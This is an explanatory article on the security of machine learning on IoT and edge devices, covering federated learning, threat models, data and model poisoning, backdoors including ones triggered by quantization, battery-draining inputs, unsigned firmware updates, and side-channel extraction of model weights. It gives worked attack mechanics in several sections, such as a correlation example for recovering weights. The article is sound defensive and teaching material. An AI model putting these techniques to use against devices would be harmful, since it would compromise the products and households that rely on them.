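# Security of machine learning on IoT and edge devices: how limited hardware, untrusted data and distributed training widen the attack surface

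## Edge learning systems and the ways they can be attacked

Machine learning on edge devices means running a learned model, and sometimes training it, on or near the equipment that gathers the data instead of in a data centre. This equipment may be a phone, a security camera, a factory sensor or a home router. Much of it belongs to the Internet of Things (IoT), a loose name for everyday and industrial objects with a network connection. Makers put models there because answers come back faster and less data crosses the network. Some data, such as speech or medical readings, are also awkward to send elsewhere. But the model is then in houses, cars and factories that its maker does not control.

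### Device classes

Edge hardware varies enormously in size. Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TinyML Security*, sort it into three classes and give example machines for each:

| Device | Class | Memory | Storage | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | IoT | 8 GB | up to 2 TB | 2.4 GHz |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 | EdgeML | 8 GB | 512 GB | 3.2 GHz |
| NUCLEO-L4R5ZI | TinyML | 640 KB | 2 MB | 120 MHz |
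| CY8CPROTO-062-4343W | TinyML | 1 MB | 2 MB | 150 MHz |
| DISCO-F746NG | TinyML | 340 KB | 1 MB | 216 MHz |

These figures show only one clear division between the classes. The Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) and the Samsung phone are in different classes, even though they have the same memory and similar clock speeds. They differ in where inference happens, the step in which a trained model produces an output for a new input. A traditional IoT device gathers data and sends them to a cloud server, while an EdgeML device runs the model itself. A Raspberry Pi can therefore belong to either class, and Huckelberry and colleagues elsewhere describe it as a machine that runs models.

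TinyML is machine learning on microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside appliances and sensors. The NUCLEO board has about one thirteen-thousandth of the phone's memory, but its clock is only about 27 times slower, so memory usually runs out first. An EdgeML device can borrow most of its security measures from laptops and servers, but a microcontroller often cannot.

### A fleet of home gateways

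The running example is a hypothetical company that sells a million home gateways, the boxes that connect a household's cameras, plugs and speakers to the internet. Each gateway runs a small neural network that watches this traffic and raises an alarm when it looks abnormal. Such monitoring is needed because hijacked IoT devices can cause serious disruption. The Mirai botnet, a network of such devices, knocked out communications along the US East Coast in 2016 (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems*). The same paper describes the usual detection method, which is to collect traffic, build a profile of normal behaviour and treat departures from it as anomalies. In the example, the gateways build that profile jointly, each training on its own household's traffic, much as in the published system DÏoT.

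The natural comparison is the same detector built centrally. Here the maker buys a few hundred devices, records their traffic in its own laboratory, has engineers check the recordings and trains in a data centre. The finished detector stays there too, and the gateways merely forward summaries of their traffic for it to judge. Following the data through both designs shows who controls each step:

| Step | Gateways that learn jointly | Central detector |
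|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The household's devices produce the traffic, and so does anyone who has broken into one | Engineers produce the training traffic; households produce the live traffic |
| Preprocessing | The maker's code, on a box in the customer's house | The maker's code, partly on the box and partly in the data centre |
| Inference | On the box | In the data centre |
| Local training | On the box, from traffic that nobody has checked | None; the maker trains on checked recordings |
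| Upload | The box sends a change to the model | The box sends traffic summaries, for judging only |
| Aggregation | The maker's server combines the changes | None |
| Return of a new model | The server sends the model to the boxes | The model stays put; the box receives alarms |

A trust boundary is a line across which one party must accept data or code that it cannot fully check. In both designs, one such boundary lies between the home network and the detector, because the detector must process whatever the camera sends. The gateway is harder to classify because the maker wrote its software, but the customer owns the box and can open it. The maker therefore controls preprocessing, inference and training only while the gateway still runs the code it shipped with.

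The joint design has a boundary at the upload that the central one lacks. The maker's server receives a long list of numbers but cannot see the traffic behind them, and the household cannot see what the server does with those numbers. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google about systems that run on millions of devices, still lists as unsolved the problem of verifying that a server applies differential privacy (noise that hides any one person's contribution) as promised. The returning model also crosses a boundary, since the gateway must accept it without verification.

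IoT systems can have more layers than this. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, point out that gateways and roadside units may combine the updates of several smaller devices. In that case, a step that the table places on the maker's server happens on equipment in the field.

A maker can also combine the two designs by training the model centrally and then installing it on the gateways. The hardware is just as exposed, but there are no uploads to falsify. Some of the problems with edge learning therefore come from where the model runs, and others from where it trains.

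### One round of federated learning

Joint training of the kind the gateways do usually takes the form of federated learning, in which devices compute changes to a model from their own data and a server combines them. The participating devices are the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term and the standard algorithm, federated averaging. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round into five steps:

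1. The server picks a set of clients, $S_t$, from those that are eligible. A phone may count as eligible only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current weights $w_t$ and a training program.
3. Each client $k$ runs the program on its own data. For every small batch $b$ of examples it nudges the weights downhill on the error, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. After one or more passes it holds its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
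4. The server collects the results, and may drop stragglers once enough clients have reported.
5. The server computes the new shared model.

In federated averaging the last step is a weighted mean, in which a client with more examples counts for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$. If three gateways hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their models enter the mean with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Each client's update is the change it made to the model, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Because the weights sum to one, the new model equals the old one plus the weighted mean of these updates. The formula includes no check on its inputs, and the server normally knows even $n_k$ only from the client's report.

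McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on its own set of 600 images, and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every selected client has to receive the full current model before it trains, so anyone who takes part in training can obtain the weights.

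Federated learning takes two forms that differ greatly in scale. In cross-device training, the clients are phones, wearables or IoT devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical population between a million and ten billion, though a smaller product may have only thousands. The server selects 50 to 5,000 clients for each round, and training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, or one to ten days. In cross-silo training, the clients are two to a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) still makes the same distinction, and adds that each organisation is expected to participate throughout training.

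The difference in size affects how well the server can identify and track its clients. A hospital has a name, presumably a contract, and a record of what it sent in earlier rounds. Avent and colleagues describe cross-device clients as having no identifiers that the server can use, probably taking part only once in a given task, and dropping out of a round at a rate of 5% or more. The server therefore cannot build up a history of each client's good and bad behaviour.

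The gateways fall somewhere in between. Unlike phones, they are always plugged in and online, and the maker could track them by serial number. But there are far too many to vet. If the server selects 1,000 of the million gateways in each round and an attacker controls 1% of the fleet, each round will include ten of the attacker's gateways on average. After 1,000 rounds, a typical gateway will have taken part once.

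### Attack surface, threat models and types of attack

A system's attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker can put something in, change something or read something out. Some of these points may be very hard to reach, so a system with more of them is not necessarily less safe. Judging this requires a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

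The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides attackers' goals into three types. An attacker may want to disrupt the system's availability, for instance by causing so many false alarms that households switch the detector off. An attacker may also want to violate its integrity, so that one particular botnet goes undetected, or to compromise privacy, for instance by finding out which devices a family owns. The taxonomy also lists attackers' capabilities, which include control over training data, model parameters, inputs at the time of use and source code. Some attackers have only the ability to send queries and read the answers.

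An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the system, including its training data) to black-box (little or nothing beyond the answers to queries), with gray-box in between. In federated learning, anyone who owns a participating gateway can get the model's architecture and current weights, but not other households' traffic. This is one of NIST's examples of gray-box knowledge. The same person starts with only black-box access to the central detector.

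Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in a survey also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, add that a threat model should specify how many queries the attacker can make, how much computing time they have, and which kinds of change to an input are allowed. The last of these restricts attacks on network traffic, because a botnet's packets must still do their job after being altered to avoid detection.

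The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker tampers with. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that the trained model gives the wrong output, without altering the model itself. The changed input is called an adversarial example. For example, a botnet author might space out packets until the detector scores them as normal.

Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from without changing the training code. For example, a hijacked camera could send slightly odd traffic every day until the gateway's model learns to classify it as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker sends a falsified update in place of the one that honest training would produce. NIST uses the term more broadly, for any attack that works through control of the model's parameters, including a tampered model from a supplier. Vassilev and colleagues observe that data poisoning applies to every kind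 of learning, whereas model poisoning is most prevalent in federated learning and in supply chains. This hints that the edge setting adds risk, though how often researchers study an attack is weak evidence of how often it is used.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, called the trigger. For example, the detector might work perfectly except that it ignores any traffic containing packets of one unusual size. Either kind of poisoning can plant a backdoor, but the attacker must then put the trigger into live traffic to use it. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss backdoors because the model behaves well on inputs without the trigger.

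The remaining attacks steal information. Model extraction recovers a model's weights, architecture or behaviour without permission, either through many queries or through side channels, which are physical by-products of computation such as electromagnetic emissions. It is often a first step, because an attacker who has the weights can prepare much more effective evasion attacks. A participant in the gateway fleet does not need to extract the model, but extraction matters a good deal to an outsider, and also in the hybrid design if the maker locks the installed model.

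Attackers may try to determine whether a particular record was in the training set (membership inference), recover the record itself (reconstruction), or learn facts about the data as a whole, such as what share of homes own a certain medical device (property inference). NIST considers such leaks only from models already in use. Federated learning also exposes every update during training, and *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in IoT Systems* (Cartmell and Williams, 2026) names three possible observers: a server that follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives, a malicious client, and an eavesdropper on the connection.

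### The claim, and what counts against it

Dang and colleagues state that distributing learning expands the attack surface. They list the updates, aggregation logic, communication channels, client identities and coordination machinery as possible new targets. McMahan and colleagues claimed nearly the opposite when they introduced federated learning. They wrote that it can greatly reduce privacy and security risks because an attacker can target only the device, whereas central storage exposes both the device and the cloud.

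McMahan and colleagues are concerned with the theft of raw data. A breach of a central store can expose everyone's data at once, and removing the names does not make it safe, because a thief can match the records against other data sets. They also concede that federated learning requires some trust in the server. Dang and colleagues instead count the places where somebody could tamper with a system. A system can easily be less exposed to the theft of raw data and still have more places where somebody could tamper with it.

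The central detector in the example avoids this danger for training data only because its training traffic comes from a laboratory. McMahan and colleagues argue that convenient substitute data often differ from the data devices process in use (people do not write chat messages the way they write Wikipedia), and a few hundred devices in a laboratory will hardly resemble those in a million homes. If the maker collects customers' traffic to close the gap, it creates the dangerous central store, and the data are no longer curated as laboratory data are, since they come from the same homes that nobody vouches for. Engineers can still inspect the collected traffic, which they cannot do when it never leaves the house.

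The claim to test is that each special property of the edge either adds an entry point or removes a defence. For example, a gateway that a stranger can buy and take apart would add an entry point, and training data that no engineer may inspect would remove a defence. Evidence for the claim has to show an attack that succeeds at the edge but would fail, or take more effort, against the central detector. An attack that works equally well on both is a problem for machine learning in general, so it isn't evidence for the claim. Evasion is probably such an attack, because the botnet author can space out packets whichever detector is in use.

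## Limited memory, computing power and energy

Claims that small devices are insecure often combine the idea that these devices lack the resources to run the defences servers use with the idea that their small models are easier to fool. The two ideas need separate evidence, because a device with plenty of room for encryption may still run an easily fooled model, and a robust model may run on a board that accepts updates from anyone.

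Both ideas mostly concern microcontrollers. The home gateways in the running example are probably closer to a Raspberry Pi, so suppose the same company also sells a battery-powered sensor that listens for breaking glass. It has 640 KB of working memory and 2 MB of storage, like the NUCLEO board, and its model takes 500 KB.

### A memory budget

One possible defence against evasion is an ensemble, in which several models vote on each input, in the hope that an input that fools one will not fool the others. To update safely, a device keeps the old model until the new one has arrived intact, so that it still has a model if the battery dies during the download.

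| Arrangement | Storage for models | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.5 MB | 1.5 MB |
| One model and a spare copy | 1.0 MB | 1.0 MB |
| Three-model ensemble | 1.5 MB | 0.5 MB |
| Ensemble, with spare room for one member | 2.0 MB | nothing |
| Ensemble and a full spare copy | 3.0 MB | does not fit |

The device has room for the ensemble or the safe updates, but not both. Replacing the ensemble's members one at a time doesn't solve this, because it leaves no room for the program that runs them and requires software that can replace part of what is on the chip. Huckelberry and colleagues note that many of these devices have no full operating system and keep everything in a single firmware image, which an update must replace as a whole. RIOT-ML, an adaptation of a small operating system for IoT devices, can replace just the model or one layer of it.

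The extra 2.5 MB would be negligible in a data centre, but here the edge device's limited storage rules out a defence. The case is narrow, because a 200 KB model would leave room for both. The ensemble also roughly triples the computing time and energy for each decision, regardless of storage size.

### Encrypted connections

TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, encrypts messages, reveals tampering and can use certificates to prove who is at the other end. Huckelberry and colleagues state in the introduction to their survey that TLS cannot be implemented on TinyML devices. Later they write more cautiously that implementing it alongside a model may be difficult, "if even possible". They argue from the sizes of software libraries and did not run TLS on a board.

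RFC 7925, a standard published in 2016, sets out how constrained IoT devices should use TLS and the related protocol DTLS, which suits networks that may lose or reorder packets. The standard shows that engineers expected such devices to run these protocols, but not that the devices can run them alongside a neural network.

The survey's figures allow a rough check of whether TLS encryption fits on a device alongside a model. A keyword-spotting network that Banbury and colleagues measured on a board with 320 KB of working memory and 1 MB of storage leaves about 102 KB of the memory and 312 KB of the storage free. Mbed TLS, a library for small devices, needs between 45 and 300 KB of storage depending on the features chosen, and the networking software beneath it needs another 40 KB, for a total of 85 to 340 KB. The smallest version fits with 227 KB to spare, while the largest is 28 KB too big.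 Working memory also looks sufficient, since TLS has a default buffer of 16 KB and the networking software takes some tens of KB.

The glass-break sensor has more room. If it keeps two full firmware images for safe updates, each can occupy 1 MB. The model, the largest version of Mbed TLS and the networking software take up 840 KB, which leaves about 160 KB for the rest of the program. So the unqualified claim does not hold for boards of this size, at least for memory. It may still hold for smaller chips or for models that fill the board's memory. Library sizes also don't measure energy use or delay, and Huckelberry and colleagues call for benchmarks of security software and models running together.

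Basic cryptography needs little memory or computation, even on constrained devices. According to the same survey, a compact version of AES, the standard cipher, takes less than 1 KB of code and encrypts in microseconds. ECDH, a method by which two devices agree on a secret key, takes just over 1 KB and runs in milliseconds. Low-power radio protocols already use these methods, but they have had weaknesses that more memory would not have fixed. Bluetooth Low Energy offers both AES and ECDH, but flaws in how devices pair have repeatedly let attackers eavesdrop or insert themselves between two devices. Version 1.1 of LoRaWAN, a long-range protocol, prevents many known attacks, but its compatibility mode can make some of them possible again.

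### Updates over the air

A manufacturer with a million sensors in people's homes has to update them by radio. Huckelberry and colleagues rate an attack on this channel 7.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale where 7 and above is high. They rate evasion 4.2 and overwriting a device's memory through a cable 6.1.

The score is high partly because the attacker needs no password, no mistake by the owner and no physical contact with the device, though they must be on the same local network and know the update format. It is also high because a successful attack can do every kind of damage at once. False firmware can send all recorded sound to the attacker, replace the model with one that does not detect breaking glass, or stop the device from working. Evasion scores lower because the survey assumes it requires physical access and counts only the harm to the model's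 decisions.

The score is based on the example of Minerva, an update system for small devices that protects its updates only with a checksum, a number computed from the file. The device recomputes the checksum to detect transmission errors, but an attacker can compute a correct one for a malicious file. The updates are also sent unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can copy the model without touching the sensor.

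A digital signature removes most of this vulnerability. The maker signs each update with a private key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key that cannot produce new signatures. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has such a scheme for small devices, called SUIT. It checks the origin and integrity of every update and can also encrypt it. In RIOT-ML, SUIT together with the networking software and cryptographic libraries takes about 55 KB of storage, or less than 3% of the glass-break sensor's 2 MB.

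The 7.5 therefore applies to an unprotected update channel, and limited memory is a weak reason for leaving one unprotected. An attacker who steals the maker's key can still get in when updates are signed, and Huckelberry and colleagues warn that the code added for signing may contain flaws of its own. The gap between this design and the central detector is also smaller than it looks, because the boxes in the central design run firmware that needs updates too. Putting the model on the device gives the attacker something more to steal or replace through a channel that already existed.

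### Defences that run on every input

Signature checks happen once per update. Defences that examine each input are harder to afford, because the device pays for them all day.

One of these defences is feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours in an image and smooths it. It then runs the model on both the original and the simplified version, and raises an alarm if the two answers differ too much. This requires at least two runs of the model instead of one. A computer can do the filtering easily, but in *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) consider it a real burden for microcontrollers that lack hardware for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic. Pixel Defend, another filter, uses a second neural network to clean the image before the main model processes it. That network grows with the size of the image, and because of hardware limits, Costa and Pinto could evaluate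 it only on their smallest images. Huckelberry and colleagues rule it out for microcontrollers.

Watching for suspicious series of queries, which can expose somebody trying to copy a model, may also cost too much on the device. With the central detector, the maker can run all of these checks on its own servers. The edge does remove defences here, and unlike encryption they don't obviously come in a 1 KB version. (Protection against side channels can be expensive as well, whereas the rules that filter bad updates in federated learning run on the server and cost the device nothing.)

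Devices with limited hardware can still use defenses that the maker completes before installation. In adversarial training, the maker adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. The finished model is no larger or slower than before, but it is less accurate on ordinary inputs. When Costa and Pinto applied a standard version to a network that detects whether a person is in the picture, the accuracy of its 8-bit form fell from 91.0% to 78.5%. On a set of ordinary objects, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.8%. For a product that must not miss a person, losing 12.5 percentage points of accuracy may be a worse problem than the attack.

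The filters did very well against small changes to an image and poorly against larger ones. But Costa and Pinto tested them on adversarial examples made for the unprotected models. An attacker who knows about a filter would design inputs to get through it, and the filters would probably do worse against those inputs than they did in these tests.

### What quantization does to a model

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A common scheme replaces each number $x$ with a whole number

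$$q = \mathrm{round}(x/s) + z,$$

where $s$ is the step between neighbouring levels and $z$ shifts the scale. With $s = 0.01$ and $z = 0$, both 0.118 and 0.123 become 12. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes a model up to four times smaller and at least three times faster, and Huckelberry and colleagues call it a necessity on microcontrollers.

It seems natural that a cruder model should be easier to fool. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, argue for roughly the opposite. An adversarial example has to carry an input across the model's decision boundary, the border between inputs that receive different answers. With more precise weights, a network can draw finer boundaries, which tend to pass closer to the data. Their geometric model gives the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary as

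$$\bar{\epsilon} \approx \frac{1}{2^{\,q+1/2}\, n^{3/2}},$$

where $q$ is here the number of bits per weight and $n$ the number of values in an input. Each extra bit halves the distance, so a 1-bit network should have 128 times the margin of an 8-bit one. This rests on strong assumptions, among them that the regions between boundaries are all the same size and that the data are spread evenly within them. It describes how finely a network could divide up the inputs, and training need not make it do so. On handwritten digits, the real networks did much better than the worst case that the model predicts.

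Gorsline and colleagues trained small networks with weights of 1 to 10 bits and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error. On the digits, more bits gave higher accuracy when $\epsilon$ was below 0.01, but fewer bits did in stronger attacks, which went up to 0.5. 1-bit weights were the most accurate in these stronger attacks, because a coarse decision boundary has wide margins. On a task with two interlocking spirals of points, the effect of precision reversed only at about 0.125, and networks with very few bits did little better than guessing even without an attack, because their boundaries were too coarse to follow the spirals.

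This was a single simple attack. Costa and Pinto tried ten, on three networks built for microcontrollers, in 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions. They rounded the models after training, and rounded the activations (the intermediate results) as well as the weights. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy without an attack was 88.3%, 88.2% and 87.5% respectively. Under attack it was:

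| Attack | What the attacker sees | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit, with inputs made for the 32-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Class probabilities | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, limit per pixel | Class probabilities | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square, limit on total change | Class probabilities | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Boundary | Final answer only | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
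| GeoDA | Final answer only | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool | Everything | 6.6% | – | – | 78.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, limit per pixel | Everything | 0.0% | – | – | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | Everything | 7.1% | – | – | 9.8% |

The dashes are there because Costa and Pinto could not compute exact gradients for the rounded models. A gradient shows how the error changes as each pixel changes, and attackers with full access to the model use it to decide how to alter the pixels.

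The 8-bit column seems to show excellent protection against ZOO, but the average change that ZOO made to the pictures was 0.00. The attack never got started. ZOO estimates the gradient by nudging one pixel slightly up and slightly down and comparing the outputs:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

If the nudge $h$ is smaller than the rounding step, both versions round to the same picture, so the outputs are identical and the estimated gradient is zero, which gives the attacker no direction to follow. Larger nudges can make the output jump, and the estimate then becomes very large. Researchers call this gradient masking. Costa and Pinto found that 70% of the estimated gradient values were zero for the 32-bit model and 88% for the 8-bit one.

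Gradient masking makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. An attacker can craft an input on a full-precision copy of the model, where gradients are usable, and then use it against the 8-bit model. This lowers the 8-bit model's accuracy from 82.3% to 29.9% with the Square attack, and to 9.8%, about the same as random guessing, with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks.

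Weaker attacks transfer badly from the 32-bit model to the 8-bit model. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the 32-bit model's decision boundary. Rounding easily undoes such a small change, so the 8-bit model is still 78.4% accurate. The Boundary attack also transfers badly, but it works very well directly against the 8-bit model because it needs only the model's final answer, not its gradient.

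Costa and Pinto nevertheless conclude that 8-bit models are generally more robust because their inputs lie farther from the decision boundary, but their transfer results cast doubt on this. The Boundary attack had to change the pictures about seven times as much to fool the 8-bit model (an average distance of 1.38, against 0.19 for the 32-bit model). Yet AutoAttack's pictures differed from the originals by only 0.17 on average and fooled the 8-bit model nine times out of ten. The Boundary attack therefore missed adversarial examples much closer than 1.38, and the wider margin seems to be at least partly another effect of a badly guided search.

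Bernhard and colleagues had come to a similar view in 2019. Huckelberry and colleagues report that Bernhard's team found that networks with 1 to 4 bits performed much like 32-bit ones on adversarial examples, and that quantization alone is a weak defence. The team also found that rounding the activations could mask the gradient, while rounding only the weights did not. Results vary, however. Under direct ZOO attack, a 16-bit model for coffee-plant diseases scored 80%, below both its 32-bit version (92%) and its 8-bit version (97%). On the whole, these experiments give little reason to think that quantization makes a model easier to fool or protects it much against a competent attacker.

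These results also leave part of the original question open. Costa and Pinto compared each small network with a quantized version of itself, and even the unquantized version was small enough for a microcontroller. The central detector could use a network a thousand times larger. The comparison doesn't show whether that network would be harder to fool, because quantization doesn't change the number of weights. The small network was easy to fool even at 32 bits, where AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 7.1%.

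### Backdoors that wait for quantization

An attacker can exploit rounding by supplying a model that behaves normally at 32-bit precision but acquires a backdoor when the customer quantizes it.

Suppose a neuron fires when its total input exceeds 0.5, and a trigger pattern activates 60 of its connections, each with a weight of 0.006. At full precision the total is 0.36, so the neuron does not fire. Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.01 raises each one to 0.01 and the total to 0.60, so the neuron fires. An ordinary input activates too few of these connections to make the neuron fire in either version. Real attacks spread this effect over a whole network by training the weights so that the model is clean before rounding and compromised after it.

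The victim here is a maker who downloads a ready-made model, checks it at full precision and then shrinks it to fit the sensor. Checking the shrunken model as well may not be enough. Huckelberry and colleagues cite work in which detection methods designed for full-precision networks failed on quantized ones. Other researchers have traced the problem to rounding each weight to the nearest level, and propose a different rounding rule. In the example, rounding half of the weights up and half down would bring the total to 0.30, and the neuron would not activate. Another defence adjusts the quantized model until the activations in each layer match those of the original.

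The first attacks of this kind assumed that the attacker knows exactly how the victim will compress the model. Huckelberry and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and later work has examined what happens when the attacker guesses wrong. The assumption may be more realistic on microcontrollers, where most developers use the same Google toolkit and so probably compress their models in similar ways.

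The central detector can avoid the problem by staying at 32 bits, but the sensor's maker has to quantize its model. Data centres often quantize models for speed too, so the vulnerability comes from quantization and is not specific to edge devices.

### Attacks on the battery

An attacker may want only to increase the work a model does, whatever it answers. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues coined the term "sponge examples" for inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. Some hardware, for example, saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an attacker can look for an input that leaves as few zeros as possible inside the network.

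A simple microcontroller offers less scope for this kind of attack. If it performs the same multiplications for every input, no input takes much more work than another. A design is more vulnerable when the amount of work depends on the input. For example, a glass-break sensor might use a tiny circuit to wake the neural network only when it detects a loud noise. An attacker can then keep waking the network with loud noises, without knowing anything about how it works.

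A hypothetical example with plausible numbers shows how this drains a battery. Suppose the battery holds 10,000 joules, the sleeping sensor draws 50 microwatts, and each awakening uses 50 millijoules. If ten loud noises an hour wake the sensor, the battery lasts about 20 months. If an attacker wakes it with a noise every ten seconds, the battery lasts 23 days. A server under the same attack would use slightly more electricity and might respond more slowly to other customers, but it would keep running.

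Attackers can also target a device through its radio. Zigbee, a protocol common in home automation, encrypts the contents of a packet but not the device's address. Huckelberry and colleagues describe attacks that use the exposed address to flood a device with packets until its battery is flat. These attacks don't involve the machine learning model, so they would also work on a sensor that only forwarded its recordings.

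The maker could limit how often the network wakes, say to 20 times an hour. That protects the battery, but a burglar could then make 20 loud noises and break the window undetected before the next hour begins.

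## Physical access to the device and its model

An attacker can buy an edge device, open it at home and study it for months, which is hard to do with a server in a locked data centre. The attacker may be able to copy the model from memory. If the memory is locked, the attacker may still be able to infer the model's weights by measuring the chip's power use and radio emissions, which depend on them. With the right equipment, an attacker can also disturb the hardware to change the data it stores.

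### Reading the stored model

Circuit boards have connections that engineers use for programming and debugging. If the manufacturer leaves these connections open, anyone with the right adapter can make an exact copy of the memory, including the model and the code that prepares its inputs. Huckelberry and colleagues cite work by Vasile's team, who extracted memory from three Amazon products and from devices by Google, LG, Samsung and Asus.

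On many microcontrollers, the device maker can prevent this with a setting. Some STMicroelectronics chips, for example, can block debugging connections from accessing memory while still accepting firmware updates. Another setting lets the processor execute code in a region of memory but not read the region as data. The processor has to read a model's weights as data, so this setting protects the program around the model better than the model itself.

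A gateway is harder to lock because devices of its size often keep their files on a separate storage chip, and a card reader can copy one common type of these chips. Huckelberry and colleagues recommend encrypting sensitive data, but the processor has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. TrustZone, the protected mode on many ARM processors, does not encrypt the working memory it secures, and the smallest ARM chips don't have it.

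### How a measurement reveals a weight

A processor uses slightly more power when it handles a number with many 1s in binary, or when it overwrites a number with one that differs in many bits. The Hamming weight is the count of 1s, and the Hamming distance is the count of changed bits. A trace is a recording of the power use, or of the electromagnetic field near the chip, during one run of the model.

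A neuron multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds the product to a running total:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

An attacker who knows the inputs can guess $w_1$, calculate $s_1$ for each input, and count the 1s in its binary form. The right guess should produce counts that rise and fall with the measured signal. The attacker then keeps that weight and moves on to $w_2$. For a neuron with 100 8-bit weights, guessing one weight at a time takes at most 25,600 guesses, whereas guessing all of them together would take $256^{100}$.

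Suppose the inputs are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the measured signal, in arbitrary units, is 2.1, 1.9, 4.2 and 3.0.

| Guessed weight | Products | Number of 1s in each | Correlation with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | −0.08 |
| 6 | 6, 18, 30, 42 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.996 |

The last column is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed from the predictions $p_i$ and the measurements $m_i$:

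$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2 \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

The attacker can rule out 5 but cannot choose between 3 and 6, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. The ambiguity usually goes away once the running total is no longer zero. A bigger difficulty is that a real signal also includes the chip's other activity, so the attacker may need millions of traces.

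This method requires the attacker to know the network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. It is often reasonable to assume that they do. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, ran 15 well-known image networks on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for cameras and robots. Each network produced a distinctive electromagnetic pattern, and one trace was enough to identify it. But the attacker had to know beforehand that the network was one of the 15.

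### What attackers have recovered from edge hardware

Researchers first used this method to steal encryption keys from smart cards. In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina and colleagues applied it to neural networks, using electromagnetic measurements of two microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights of small networks, but not the biases (constants that each neuron adds to its total). Huckelberry and colleagues later reported that the attack worked on both chips, but *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists weight extraction on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful.

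Graphics processors are much harder targets because they run hundreds of calculations at once, and the timing shifts from run to run. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two Jetson boards with an oscilloscope and a small electromagnetic probe. They first used a board with known weights to learn when each calculation shows up in the signal. An attacker targeting a consumer product can do this by buying a second one. The target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image network with about 5.3 million parameters.

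| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 128 | 1,024 |
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Layers attacked successfully | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The larger set of recovered weights is about 0.2% of the network. Horvath and colleagues needed about six minutes of computing for each 16-bit weight, and at that rate the whole network would take 60 years on one machine or about three weeks on a thousand. On the Orin Nano, the deeper layers add four products at a time, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, and the number of candidates rises from 256 to about 4.3 billion. Inputs that put zeros in three of the four places would avoid this, but it is not clear that an attacker can arrange them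 deep inside a network.

The weights in these experiments were random rather than trained. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, which is hardly possible for a company that sells gateways to the public.

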